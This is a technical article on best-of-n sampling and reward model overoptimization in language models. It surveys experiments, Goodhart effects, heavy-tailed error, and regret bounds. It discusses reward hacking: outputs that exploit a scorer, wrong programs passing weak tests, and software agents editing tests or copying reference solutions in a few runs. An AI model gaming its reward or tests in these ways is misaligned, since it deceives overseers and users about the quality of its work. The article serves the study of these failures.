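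Gao and colleagues found that gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, although they had thought the larger one might overoptimize much sooner. The gap between proxy and gold reward was also nearly the same. The larger model started from a higher gold reward and gained less from selection. They compared only two language model sizes, but the results were similar whether the proxy had 12 million or 3 billion parameters.

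### Pools of thousands on maths and science questions

Later studies replaced the gold model with answer keys and used publicly available reward models. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Audrey Huang and colleagues generated about 20,000 answers to each question and repeatedly drew pools of 8,192 (8.0 nats) from them. They compared the accuracy of the selected answers with the reference model's accuracy on a single try. The results on GSM8K are relative changes, so a rise from 50% to 55% would count as +10%.

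| Reference model | OASST (1.4B) | Gemma-RM (2B) | Llama-RM (3B) | ArmoRM (8B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | −5.6% | +4.1% | +12.1% | +13.1% |
| Phi-3-Small | −3.1% | +1.2% | +5.7% | +5.9% |
| Mistral-7B | −12.1% | +22.5% | +58.3% | +63.7% |
| Llama-3-3B | −4.4% | +11.5% | +27.4% | +30.5% |

The columns are reward models, with their sizes in billions of parameters. Choosing among 8,192 answers gave better results than taking one at random with three of the four models, but worse results with OASST, the smallest.

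*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* also covers MATH, a set of harder maths problems, and college maths and chemistry questions from the multiple-choice test MMLU. OASST finished below the reference model in nine of the 11 combinations of reference model and test, five of them by more than two standard errors. The other reward models finished above the reference model in all 33 of their combinations. The largest gain was 133%, for Mistral-7B on MATH with Llama-RM. Llama-RM beat the larger ArmoRM on MATH with every reference model tested, but ArmoRM did better on GSM8K, so a reward model's size is only a rough guide to how well it will perform.

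These figures compare only the two ends of each curve, so they can miss a higher peak in between. Yu and colleagues looked for such peaks by using OASST to select among up to 512 answers (5.2 nats) from Llama-3.2-3B and reporting both the best accuracy at any n and the accuracy at 512. Between the best n and 512, accuracy fell from 79.3% to 71.5% on GSM8K, from 11.5% to 8.5% on MATH-500, a subset of MATH, and from 17.3% to 1.7% on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Accuracy on GSM8K also rose and then fell with two newer reward models, with 0.6 and 1 billion parameters, which performed worse than OASST.

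Formatting caused some of the damage. The prompt asked for the final number after a row of hash marks, and Yu and colleagues found that many high-scoring wrong answers ignored this instruction. In one problem, Sarah does 400 pounds of laundry, four times as much as David, and Raymond does half as much as Sarah. The problem asks for the difference between Raymond's and David's amounts. One response calculated Raymond's amount as half of David's 100 pounds instead of half of Sarah's 400, so it answered 50 instead of 100. It also left out the hash marks. OASST scored this long, orderly explanation above 99.8% of the responses.

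On BIG-Bench Hard, the score collapsed to 1.7%, far below what random guessing should achieve, since many of the tasks offer a fixed list of options. The selected answers were probably often in a form that the grader could not match to the key. This is still a real failure of selection, because the user asked for a particular format, but it is weaker evidence that selection made the reasoning worse.

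### Programs that pass weak tests

For code, the proxy reward can be a set of tests that a program passes or fails. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) studies what happens when there are too few tests. A model writes programs until one passes or it has made K attempts. The proxy reward is the original tests of two programming benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, and the true reward is much larger sets of hidden tests for the same tasks. One task is to return only the positive numbers in a list. A wrong program that converted decimals to whole numbers passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

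More attempts can't filter out programs like this, so accuracy levels off below 100% even with unlimited attempts. The ceiling was lower for weaker models, because a larger share of their passing programs were wrong. Many of them could not match GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy with any number of attempts.

Whether the curve also turns down depends on the penalty for a wrong program. Stroebl and colleagues assigned a value of 1 to returning a correct program and 0 to returning none, and varied the penalty c for a wrong program that passes. Another attempt at a task is worthwhile only if correct programs make up more than c/(1 + c) of those that pass, which is 80% when c is 4.

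Suppose half of all tasks are easy, and each attempt at one has a 90% chance of producing a correct program and otherwise fails the tests. On the other half, each attempt has a 2% chance of producing a correct program and a 2% chance of producing a wrong one that passes. With a penalty of 4 for choosing a wrong program, the average value is 0.42 for one attempt, 0.44 for two, 0.41 for three and −0.25 for 200. Without the penalty, the average value is the accuracy, which rises from 46% to 75% over the same range. The early attempts solve the easy tasks, and later ones go almost entirely to the hard tasks, where half of the passing programs are wrong.

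The real tasks split similarly into easy and hard ones. In tests with up to 200 attempts and a penalty of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models shown. At high enough penalties, the best choice was not to attempt the task. The false-positive rate rose quickly with the number of attempts, K, for some models and slowly for others, and Stroebl and colleagues found no intuitive reason for the difference.

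This fall, unlike the one in best-of-n, happens because the mix of tasks that get an answer changes. For any single task, a program that passes on the hundredth attempt is no more likely to be wrong than one that passes on the first, because each attempt is an independent draw.

### Curves that keep rising

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, identify four typical shapes for the accuracy of best-of-n, and only one of them is a rise followed by a fall. The curve's initial direction follows from a short calculation. Let p be the probability that the model's answer is correct, and q the probability that a random correct answer scores higher than a random incorrect one. Best-of-2 is right if both answers are correct, or if one is correct and has the higher score:

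$$S_2 = p^2 + 2p(1-p)q, \qquad S_2 - p = p(1-p)(2q-1)$$

Accuracy therefore rises from n = 1 to n = 2 whenever q is above one half. With p = 0.5 and q = 0.7, it goes from 50% to 60%. At large n, accuracy depends only on whether the very highest scores belong to correct or incorrect answers.

| | Correct answers dominate the top scores | Incorrect answers dominate the top scores |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers usually score higher (q above ½) | Steady rise | Rise, then fall |
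| Incorrect answers usually score higher (q below ½) | Fall, then rise | Steady fall |

A test with only a few samples can therefore lead an operator to trust a reward model that would fail with more samples, or to abandon one that would have worked. A benchmark average can also hide these differences, because it combines questions on which quality changes differently as more samples are drawn.

In Huang and colleagues' experiments, accuracy kept rising as more samples were drawn for some combinations of task, language model and reward model. For one GSM8K problem, they plotted the scores of thousands of answers from a small Gemma model. With ArmoRM as the reward model, the best correct answer scored higher than every incorrect one, so the highest-scoring answer in a large enough pool would always be correct for that problem.

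In a robotics study, Khattar and colleagues found that as the pool of candidate movements grew, the simulator's scores increasingly overestimated the chosen movements, but the robot completed more tasks safely on average. This is consistent with the winner's curse, in which the overestimate can grow without quality falling.

Recent tests with software agents also found no sign of harm, but they used low values of n. In *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026), a selector model chose each of the agent's actions, such as reading a file or running a command, from four or eight proposals. The concern was that the selector might favour shortcuts, such as editing the tests or copying the reference solution. A judge model labelled only 17 of the 2,300 passing attempts as reward hacking. Nine of these came from runs with four proposals per action, four from runs with eight,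 and four from runs without selection. Results were similar for the two selectors, Kimi-K3 and Deepseek-v4.1-Flash.

Selection raised the pass rate, and almost none of the passing attempts involved cheating. But the judge was looking for shortcuts that looked deliberate, so it might not have counted honest attempts that passed only because the tests were weak, like those Stroebl and colleagues studied. Selecting from eight proposals also applies only 1.2 nats of optimization pressure per turn, although the pressure accumulates over a long run.

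Selection can also make little difference when the language model is stronger. *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (2026) tested three models of 24 to 72 billion parameters on GSM8K, drawing four solutions per problem from each. The four answers agreed in 1,082 of 1,170 cases, so the choice of selector could affect only the other 88. Only one of the unanimous answers was wrong. Majority voting reached 96.9% accuracy, and a perfect selector would have reached 99.0%. A selector that picked a wrong answer in every disputed case would still have scored 92.4%. Larger pools would contain more wrong answers, but the sharp falls measured with small models on GSM8K may not carry over to large models on the same problems.

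### From gold models to human judges

Arithmetic answers can be checked against an answer key, but no key shows which of two summaries is better. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) notes that nearly all earlier studies of overoptimization relied on synthetic settings, because human evaluation is expensive and slow. It takes about 2,500 independent judgements to estimate how often people prefer one method's answers to another's with a standard error of one percentage point. Plotting true quality against the number of samples, n, requires a similar estimate at many values of n, and the differences near the peak may be smaller than one percentage point.

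A gold model differs from human judges in ways that could make overoptimization look either milder or worse. Gao and colleagues' comparison labels always favored the answer with the higher gold score, whereas people disagree with each other and sometimes with their own earlier choices. Proxies trained on the same number of human comparisons would probably be less accurate, and quality might peak earlier. The gold model and the proxies also all started from GPT-3 models, and Gao and colleagues list correlation between reward models as one reason their results might not transfer. If the gold model and a proxy both overrate the same odd answer, it counts as a success in the experiment even though a person would judge it a failure. But the gold model may also have quirks of its own, and a proxy that doesn't copy them loses gold reward without becoming less useful to people.

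Larger proxies may also help less in practice than in the gold-model experiments. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that researchers make the gold model larger than the proxies to imitate human preferences, which are too complex for a network of limited size to capture. But a proxy the same size as a 6-billion-parameter gold model could in principle copy it exactly, and there is no guarantee that it could do the same with human preferences.

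*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) provides some direct evidence from human judges. It tested best-of-n with up to 2,048 summaries (6.6 nats) from a 1.3-billion-parameter model, and compared three learned reward models with ROUGE, an older automatic score based on how many words a summary shares with a reference summary. Selecting by ROUGE gave significantly worse summaries than selecting by the reward models, and quality declined much sooner as n grew. This suggests that the rise and fall in quality is not just an artefact of gold models. However, the experiment covered one task and one small language model, and the values of α and β from the gold-model experiments may not apply to human judges.

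The summarization study also supports Gao and colleagues' comparison of best-of-n and reinforcement learning, which used proxy reward instead of KL divergence. Human labellers judged the two methods' summaries similar in quality at the same average proxy reward, even though reinforcement learning had moved the model further from the original.

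## Why true quality turns down, and when it does not

Whether the true quality of best-of-n's output rises, levels off or falls as n grows depends on how true quality varies along the reward model's ranking. For a given prompt, let m(u) be the average true reward of the reference model's possible outputs at percentile u of proxy reward. If answers are either right or wrong, m(0.9) is the share of correct answers among outputs at the 90th percentile. With a perfect reward model, m never falls as u grows, and with a useless one it stays flat at the reference model's average true reward.

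Best-of-n picks percentile u with density $n u^{n-1}$, so its expected true reward is

$$f(n) = \int_0^1 m(u)\, n u^{n-1}\, du$$

The formula also holds when outputs tie, as long as best-of-n breaks ties at random and the tied outputs share their range of percentiles evenly.

With one sample, f is the plain average of m. As n grows, f approaches m(1), the true reward of the very highest-scoring outputs. Integration by parts gives the effect of one more sample:

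$$f(n+1) - f(n) = \int_0^1 m'(u)\, u^{n}(1-u)\, du$$

Here m′ is the slope of m. The weight $u^n(1-u)$ is never negative and is largest at u = n/(n+1). The effect of going from 10 samples to 11 therefore depends mostly on whether true reward is rising around the 91st percentile, and the effect of going from 1,000 to 1,001 depends mostly on whether it is rising around the 99.9th.

If m never decreases, more samples never lower true quality, because an extra draw either leaves the pick unchanged or replaces it with an output at a higher percentile. If m dips slightly in the middle of the range, f may still never fall, since the rises around the dip can outweigh it. But if m is falling at the very top of the range, f eventually falls too.

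A proxy that is safe for best-of-n may be unsafe for other procedures. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy unhackable if raising the expected proxy reward can never lower the expected true reward. Consider three answers, A, B and C, with proxy scores of 0, 1 and 3 and true rewards of 0, 0.9 and 1. The proxy ranks the answers correctly, so best-of-n never lowers the average true reward. But if training turned a model that always writes B into one that writes A and C equally often, the average proxy reward would rise from 1 to 1.5 while the average true reward fell from 0.9 to 0.5.

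### Random errors

The simplest error is random noise independent of the output's quality. Let true quality and error both follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of one, and let the score be their sum. On average, half of any high score is quality and half is error, so m rises steadily with the percentile.

| Samples n | Average score of the pick | Average true reward of the pick |
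|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 |

The overestimate grows with n, as the winner's curse predicts. This gap between score and quality is known as the *regressional* Goodhart effect. Each tenfold increase in samples improves quality by less than the one before, but quality never falls. Larger errors only flatten the true-reward curve. Quality also never falls with any independent error whose density has a concave logarithm, such as uniform or Laplace noise.

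Some scorers do not even overestimate true reward. If the score is the posterior mean of true reward (the average quality of outputs the scorer cannot tell apart), then outputs that score 0.7 have an average true reward of 0.7. m then rises with u by construction, so f cannot fall. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so any strictly increasing function of the posterior mean works equally well.

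A reward model trained on unlimited, correctly labelled outputs from the reference model could in principle reach this ideal. Real training sets contain very few top-ranked outputs. The best of 10,000 outputs usually falls in the top 0.01%, and a training set of 100,000 labelled outputs has only about ten in that range, so the reward model still has to extrapolate there.

### Errors with heavy tails

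Independent errors can also make true quality turn down if very large errors are common enough. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and the score is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, plus noise. The table gives the probability that an answer with a given score is correct, for normal noise with a standard deviation of one and for noise from the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with much heavier tails.

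| Score | Correct, with normal noise | Correct, with Cauchy noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 67% |
| 2 | 82% | 71% |
| 5 | 98.9% | 60% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 55% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 50.5% |

A correct answer needs an error of 9 to score 10, and an incorrect one needs an error of 10. Under the normal distribution, the smaller error is about 13,000 times as likely, so a score of 10 is nearly conclusive evidence that the answer is correct. Under the Cauchy distribution, the smaller error is only 1.2 times as likely, so a score of 10 indicates a large error but says little about whether the answer is correct.

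With Cauchy noise, best-of-n accuracy rises from 50% for a single sample to 63% for five, then drops to 61% for ten and 51.5% for 100. With normal noise, best-of-100 is correct over 90% of the time. The gains vanish under Cauchy noise because m returns to the reference model's average at the top of the ranking. If true quality had an even heavier tail than the error, the highest scores would still indicate quality and the gains would continue. Squeezing the scores into a range from 0 to 1 would not help, because it leaves their order unchanged.

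If the reward's error is independent noise, best-of-n is on average at least as good as a single draw, however heavy the noise's tail. Every output receives the same kind of error, so a better output is always at least as likely to win as a worse one. In the experiments by Huang and colleagues, selection with the OASST reward model usually did worse than the reference model. Leaving aside sampling error, independent noise can't produce that result, so OASST must have systematically favoured some bad answers.

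*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies heavy-tailed reward error in training, where a KL penalty is supposed to limit the damage. It proves that if the error is light-tailed, loosening the penalty lets the optimal model reach arbitrarily high true reward. If the error is heavy-tailed, some models reach arbitrarily high proxy reward with no more true reward than the starting model.

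A small calculation shows how this can happen with little KL divergence. If outputs with a score of 10,000 appear once in 100 million draws, raising their share to 1% adds 100 points to the average proxy reward and only 0.13 nats of KL divergence. The other 99% of outputs stay as they were, so true quality barely changes. With normally distributed scores, outputs ten standard deviations above average appear about once in $10^{23}$ draws. Raising their share to 1% adds only 0.1 standard deviations to the average proxy reward and 0.48 nats of KL divergence. Best-of-n cannot make a change as precise as the one in the first example, because it would need around 100 million samples to find a 10,000-point output.

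Kwa and colleagues also adapted a search method to measure the tails of existing reward models, and found them consistent with light-tailed error. Heavy-tailed noise is therefore not the most likely explanation for the declines in true quality that researchers have measured, although Kwa and colleagues warn that future reward sources could have it.

### Outputs that exploit the scorer

The remaining explanation is that the highest-scoring outputs differ in kind from the rest. Within the usual range of scores, a higher score goes with better quality, but at the extreme it no longer does. This is the *extremal* Goodhart effect. The long, orderly and wrong solution to the laundry problem is an example.

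A simple curve with this shape is

$$m(u) = u - u^{10}$$

True reward follows the score closely at first, reaches 0.70 at the 77th percentile, and returns to zero at the top. Substituting it into the integral gives

$$f(n) = \frac{n}{n+1} - \frac{n}{n+10} = \frac{9n}{(n+1)(n+10)}$$

This function peaks at n = √10, or about 3.2. Best-of-3 gives an expected true reward of 0.519, compared with 0.409 for a single sample. Ten samples are no better than one, and at n = 100 the expected true reward falls to 0.081.

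Exploits can also be rare and severe. Let a share ε of outputs be worthless but always receive the highest scores, while the scorer ranks all the others perfectly. Best-of-n returns a good output only if the pool contains no exploit, which has probability $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. If the true reward of an ordinary output is its percentile among ordinary outputs, then

$$f(n) = \frac{n}{n+1}(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

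Expected true reward is highest at about $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ samples, where $\varepsilon$ is the fraction of outputs that are exploits. If one output in 200 is an exploit, the best setting is 14 samples, with an expected true reward of 0.87. By 500 samples, it falls to 0.08. The decline starts when only 7% of pools contain an exploit, because by then another ordinary output adds very little, while the chance of drawing an exploit is the same for every sample. Making exploits 100 times rarer moves the peak only tenfold, to 141 samples.

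Errors at the top of the ranking matter far more than errors elsewhere, and the usual accuracy tests can fail to show this. Two hypothetical scorers illustrate the problem, with true reward again measured as a percentile. One orders the better half of outputs perfectly and the worse half at random. The other ranks every output correctly except the worst 1%, which it places at the top.

| | Random order in the worse half | Worst 1% placed at the top |
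|---|---|---|
| Pairs ordered correctly | 87.5% | 98% |
| True reward, one sample | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| True reward, best-of-4 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| True reward, best-of-100 | 0.99 | 0.37 |

The second scorer is better at comparing random pairs, which is how developers commonly test reward models, but it is much worse for heavy selection. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that, in policy-gradient reinforcement learning, ranking accuracy counts every wrong reward as harmful, even though an error's effect depends on which outputs gain probability during training.

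Khalaf and colleagues built this kind of error into an experiment. They generated 60,000 responses to one summarization prompt with the small model Pythia-1.4B and scored them with a reward model. They made the proxy reward equal to the true reward for most responses, but reversed the relationship for a chosen share at the top, so a higher proxy reward there meant a lower true reward. As n grew, the expected true reward of best-of-n rose and then fell, as expected from the integral for such an m. Even when the reversal affected only the top 5%, soft best-of-n with a well-chosen temperature gave about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n from around 50 samples onward.

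### How many times the curve can turn

In all these examples, f has at most one peak. With a general guarantee of this, an operator who saw quality start to fall could stop testing larger values of n. Khalaf and colleagues state such a theorem for methods in which a stronger setting always shifts probability toward higher-scoring outputs, including best-of-n and best-of-Poisson. For "any bounded, non-negative true reward", they write, f either moves in one direction throughout or has exactly one turning point.

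The possible curves have the same four shapes that Yano and colleagues describe, but Khalaf and colleagues classify them by the slope of m at the two ends of the ranking. They call the result monotonic improvement if m rises at both ends and immediate decline if it falls at both. If m rises at the bottom and falls at the top, the result is reward hacking, and the reverse is what they call reward grokking. Although they describe hacking as inevitable, the theorem also allows monotonic improvement.

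As worded, the theorem is false. Adding one term to the earlier example gives a counterexample:

$$m(u) = u - u^{10} + 0.5\,u^{100}$$

This m is bounded and never negative. It climbs to 0.70 at the 77th percentile, drops to 0.23 at the 98th, and recovers to 0.5 at the top. In words, a band of appealing but poor outputs sits just below a small group of fairly good ones. The expected true reward is now

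$$f(n) = \frac{n}{n+1} - \frac{n}{n+10} + \frac{n}{2(n+100)}$$

| Samples n | f for u − u¹⁰ | f for u − u¹⁰ + 0.5u¹⁰⁰ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.409 | 0.414 |
| 3 | 0.519 | 0.534 |
| 10 | 0.409 | 0.455 |
| 54 | 0.138 | 0.313 |
| 100 | 0.081 | 0.331 |
| 1,000 | 0.009 | 0.463 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.496 |

The second curve rises, falls until n = 54, and then climbs toward 0.5. It would count as monotonic improvement under the four-regime classification because m rises at both ends.

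Here the first peak is still the best setting, but only because of the numbers chosen. With 0.8 in place of 0.5, the first peak is at n = 4, with a true reward of 0.545, but every n above 160 does better, and f approaches 0.8. An operator who tested up to 64 samples would choose n = 4. The second turn also affects HedgeTune, a tuning procedure by Khalaf and colleagues that looks for the setting where the slope of f is zero, because the low point near n = 54 meets that condition as well as the peak.

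The proof misapplies a theorem by the mathematician Samuel Karlin. The theorem limits how often an average can change sign as the distribution changes, provided the function being averaged stays fixed. In the proof, that function is the true reward multiplied by the rate at which the log-density changes with n, so it also changes with n. The requirement that true reward be non-negative does not limit the turning points, because adding a constant to every reward satisfies it without moving any of them.

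The conclusion does hold if m itself changes direction only once. Suppose m rises up to percentile c and falls after it. Dividing the effect of one more sample by $c^n$ doesn't change its sign and gives

$$\frac{f(n+1)-f(n)}{c^n} = \int_0^1 m'(u)\left(\frac{u}{c}\right)^{n}(1-u)\,du$$

As n grows, the factor $(u/c)^n$ shrinks below c, where the slope is positive, and grows above c, where the slope is negative. The integral therefore decreases as n grows, and once it is negative it stays negative. So f either rises to a single peak and then falls, or falls from the first extra sample. If m falls and then rises, the same argument with the signs reversed shows that f has at most one low point. More generally, f cannot change direction more often than m does. The argument also applies to best-of-Poisson, where the weight on the slope is $u(1-u)e^{-\mu(1-u)}$.

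In their slides for NeurIPS 2025, a machine learning conference, Khalaf and colleagues state the theorem informally for any "greedy" method, meaning one in which raising the setting makes higher-scoring responses more likely. They add no condition on the true reward, so the counterexample applies to this version too.

The four regimes need a second correction, because the slope of m at the bottom of the ranking doesn't determine whether the first extra sample helps. For n = 1, the weight is u(1 − u), which is spread over the whole range and vanishes at both ends. If m rises over the lowest tenth of scores and falls steadily back over the rest, Khalaf and colleagues' classification predicts reward hacking, but best-of-2 is already worse than a single draw. The first extra sample helps exactly when true reward and proxy percentile are positively correlated over all outputs. For answers that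 are either right or wrong, this is equivalent to Yano and colleagues' condition that a random correct answer usually outscores a random incorrect one.

It is plausible to assume that true quality changes direction only once when the highest-ranked samples all use the same kind of exploit. Gao and colleagues' gold-reward curve rose and fell only once, even with 60,000 samples. But that curve was an average over many prompts, and averaging affects the number of turns.

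### Averages over many prompts

Each prompt has its own m, because u ranks an output only against other outputs for the same prompt. *InfAlign* (2024), which trains models for later use with methods such as best-of-n, likewise calibrates rewards for each prompt before transforming them.

The average curve over a set of prompts follows from the average of their m functions, which can change direction more often than any one of them. Suppose half of the prompts have m(u) = 2(u − u¹⁰), so that quality rises and then falls, and the other half have m(u) = u¹⁰⁰, so that only the very highest scores indicate a good answer. Their average is the counterexample above. True reward peaks at three samples on the first half and rises with every sample on the second, but the average over all prompts peaks at three samples, falls until 54 and then rises again.

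The number of samples that maximizes average true reward can also be a poor choice for every prompt in the average. In the model of rare exploits, if exploits again make up a fixed share of outputs, one in 100 on half of the prompts and one in 10,000 on the other half, the best settings are about 10 and 100 samples respectively. Average true reward peaks at 0.871 with 14 samples for every prompt, but using the best n for each kind of prompt would raise it to 0.901. Most of the loss is on the prompts with rarer exploits, which get too few samples. Using 100 samples everywhere would be far worse, because true reward on the prompts with more common exploits would fall to 0.36.

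Different scoring errors cause the same difficulty as different prompts. When Khattar and colleagues varied how strongly their robot favoured high-scoring movements, no single setting was best on both of their measures under every kind of simulator fault.

The average true reward can keep rising while the reward on a minority of prompts falls sharply. If the scorer is perfect on 90% of prompts, and on the other 10% one output in 100 is an exploit, going from 10 samples to 37 raises the average true reward from 0.90 to 0.94 but lowers it from 0.82 to 0.67 on the affected prompts.

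## What determines where the peak lies

The curve m(u) determines the peak exactly, but estimating it for each prompt requires many outputs with known true rewards. Two theories relate the best setting to quantities that are easier to estimate. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* uses how often the reference model writes good answers and the average size of the reward model's errors. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses the number of comparisons in the reward model's training data.

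### Coverage and average error

Huang and colleagues judge best-of-n against a *comparator*, which can be any distribution over answers with a high expected true reward. Regret here is the comparator's expected true reward minus that of best-of-n. *Coverage* is how much probability the reference model already gives to good outputs, and a coefficient C measures it:

$$C = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^*}\left[\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

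Here π* is the comparator. Suppose 5% of the reference model's answers are correct, and the comparator returns only those, in the same relative proportions. Each correct answer is then 20 times as likely under the comparator as under the reference model, so C = 20. A larger C means poorer coverage.

The reward model's error, ε², is the average squared difference between the proxy and true rewards over the reference model's outputs. For a verifier that scores outputs only 0 or 1, ε² is the share of outputs it misjudges, so ε = 0.01 means one mistake in 10,000 outputs.

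If both rewards lie between 0 and 1 and n is large enough compared with C, then up to a constant factor

$$\text{regret} \lesssim \frac{C \ln(1/\varepsilon)}{n} + \sqrt{n\,\varepsilon^2}$$

The best-of-n bound by Aminian and colleagues only falls as n grows, but this bound also has a term that rises with n, so it is smallest at some finite n.

The falling term accounts for the risk that the pool contains nothing as good as the comparator's answers. Its derivation compares best-of-n with a rule that uses the same n draws to imitate the comparator by rejection sampling. Best-of-n picks an answer with at least as high a proxy reward as that rule does, so it can do worse than the comparator only if the imitation fails or the proxy is wrong. The imitation misses mainly outputs that the comparator makes more than about n/ln(1/ε) times as likely as the model being sampled does. Since this ratio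 averages C over the comparator's outputs, such outputs can make up at most a share C ln(1/ε)/n of what the comparator returns.

The rising term accounts for the proxy's errors. Best-of-n makes no output more than n times as likely, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error on its picks is at most √n times ε, the proxy's root-mean-square error. To come close to this limit, the proxy's errors must all be at the top of its ranking. Suppose it overrates the 1/n of outputs it ranks highest by ε√n and scores the rest correctly. Its mean squared error is then ε², but best-of-n picks one of the overrated outputs about 63% of the time.

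Without the logarithm and the constants, the bound is C/n + ε√n. Setting its derivative to zero gives

$$-\frac{C}{n^2} + \frac{\varepsilon}{2\sqrt{n}} = 0, \qquad n = \left(\frac{2C}{\varepsilon}\right)^{2/3}$$

If ε is eight times smaller, the balancing n is four times larger. The regret bound at that n is proportional to $(C\varepsilon^2)^{1/3}$, so it falls to a quarter. The table shows the simplified formula for C = 20.

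| Root error ε | Mistakes by a yes-or-no verifier | Balancing n | Bound on regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 in 100 | 54 | 1.11 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 | 252 | 0.24 |
| 0.00125 | 1 in 640,000 | 1,008 | 0.06 |

Regret cannot exceed 1, so the first row provides no guarantee, even though a verifier that is right 99% of the time would be good. The missing constants could also change every n in the table. The formula is more useful for judging how n should change when the reward model improves than for choosing n itself.

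### What best-of-n cannot guarantee

The bound cannot be improved much. For any $n$ above a small constant, Huang and colleagues construct a case with good coverage in which regret is at least proportional to $\sqrt{n\varepsilon^2}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. They also show that for every $n$ there is a case in which regret is at least proportional to $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, so an operator who knows only $C$ and $\varepsilon$ cannot choose an $n$ that guarantees lower regret.

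No algorithm, with any amount of sampling, can guarantee regret below $\tfrac{1}{4}\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$, which is proportional to ε. If ε is 0.001, $\varepsilon^{2/3}$ is ten times larger than ε. A more cautious selection rule from the same paper achieves this bound up to a constant factor. Best-of-n does not, because n controls both how many candidates are drawn and how strongly the rule favours high scores, so it cannot search for rare good answers without also favouring high scores more strongly.

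These limits describe the worst case, which can differ for each n, so the peak for a particular reward model may follow another rule. In the earlier model of rare exploits, the root error ε is the square root of the exploits' share of outputs, and the best n is about 1/ε. Making ε eight times smaller then allows eight times as many samples instead of four times as many.

### Stronger coverage

The rule changes if no single output is much more likely under the comparator than under the reference model. Let $C_\infty$ be the largest value of the ratio whose average is C. For n of at least $C_\infty$, the bound becomes

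$$\text{regret} \lesssim e^{-n/C_\infty} + \sqrt{n\,\varepsilon^2}$$

The falling term now shrinks exponentially, so an n of about $C_\infty \ln(1/\varepsilon)$ is enough. The regret bound at that n is proportional to ε, up to a logarithmic factor, so a well-tuned best-of-n nearly matches the limit on what any algorithm can achieve.

Questions with right and wrong answers are the clearest example. If the comparator returns the reference model's own correct answers in their usual proportions, every ratio is the same and $C_\infty = C$. If 5% of the reference model's answers are correct, the chance that n draws contain no correct answer is $0.95^n$, or roughly $e^{-n/20}$. The rule gives 92 samples for ε = 0.01 and 134 for ε = 0.00125, so cutting ε by a factor of eight raises n by less than half. With that many samples, the pool almost certainly contains a correct answer, and further draws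 mostly add chances for the reward model to make a mistake.

For open-ended answers, $C_\infty$ can be far larger than C. Suppose the comparator returns an ordinary correct answer 99.9% of the time and a brilliant one 0.1% of the time. If the reference model writes an ordinary correct answer 5% of the time, as before, and the brilliant one once in a million attempts, $C_\infty$ is 1,000 but C is only about 21.

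*The Coverage Principle* (2025) uses a finer measure that leaves out such rare outputs, which adds only a little to the bound on regret. For a cutoff B, the measure is the share of the comparator's outputs that are at least B times as likely under the comparator as under the reference model. If that share is at most one half and the reward is exact, $2B\ln(1/\eta)$ samples limit the regret to the share plus η. In the example, B = 20 leaves out only the brilliant answer, so 276 samples keep the regret within 0.2 percentage points. Errors in an imperfect reward model add to this regret.

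### Misordered pairs instead of squared errors

The earlier theory, which Block co-wrote, measures the proxy's error by mean squared error. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) object that doubling every proxy score changes this error but doesn't change which outputs best-of-n picks. They instead measure error by e, the share of pairs of reference outputs that the proxy ranks in the wrong order. They also replace expected true reward with the win rate against the reference model, because people usually judge open-ended answers by comparing them.

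Ignoring logarithms and constants, their bound on the loss in win rate is ne + C/n, which is smallest at

$$n = \sqrt{\frac{C}{e}}$$

Reducing the share of misordered pairs a hundredfold therefore allows ten times as many samples. The rare-exploit model follows the same power law because its share of misordered pairs is about twice its share of exploits.

Sriraman and Block prove that, under this measure, no rule working from the samples and their proxy scores can improve on the guarantee of well-tuned best-of-n by more than a logarithmic factor. The earlier lower bound relied on rare outputs with very high true reward. Missing one can greatly reduce expected reward but hardly affects the win rate, because an answer's margin of victory doesn't count. An operator who mainly wants to avoid losing comparisons can therefore rely on well-tuned best-of-n, but one looking for an occasional exceptional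 answer may do better with another rule. Both still have to tune n, because the win rate can fall when n is too large.

If an ordinary reward model puts 20% of pairs in the wrong order and C is 20, the simplified bound is smallest at n = 10, where it equals 4. The loss in win rate can never exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative for every n.

### Errors at the top of the ranking

Mean squared error and misordered pairs are both averages over all of the reference model's outputs, so neither shows whether the errors lie at the top of the ranking. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, consider two reward models whose m curves agree everywhere except in the top share δ of outputs. If true reward lies between 0 and 1, the expected true reward of best-of-n differs between the two by at most

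$$1 - (1-\delta)^n$$

If a defect in the reward affects only the top 0.1% of outputs, the chance that at least one of n samples falls in that range is 1% at n = 10 and 63% at n = 1,000. A defect confined to the top fraction δ of outputs therefore has almost no effect until n approaches 1/δ, however severe it is.

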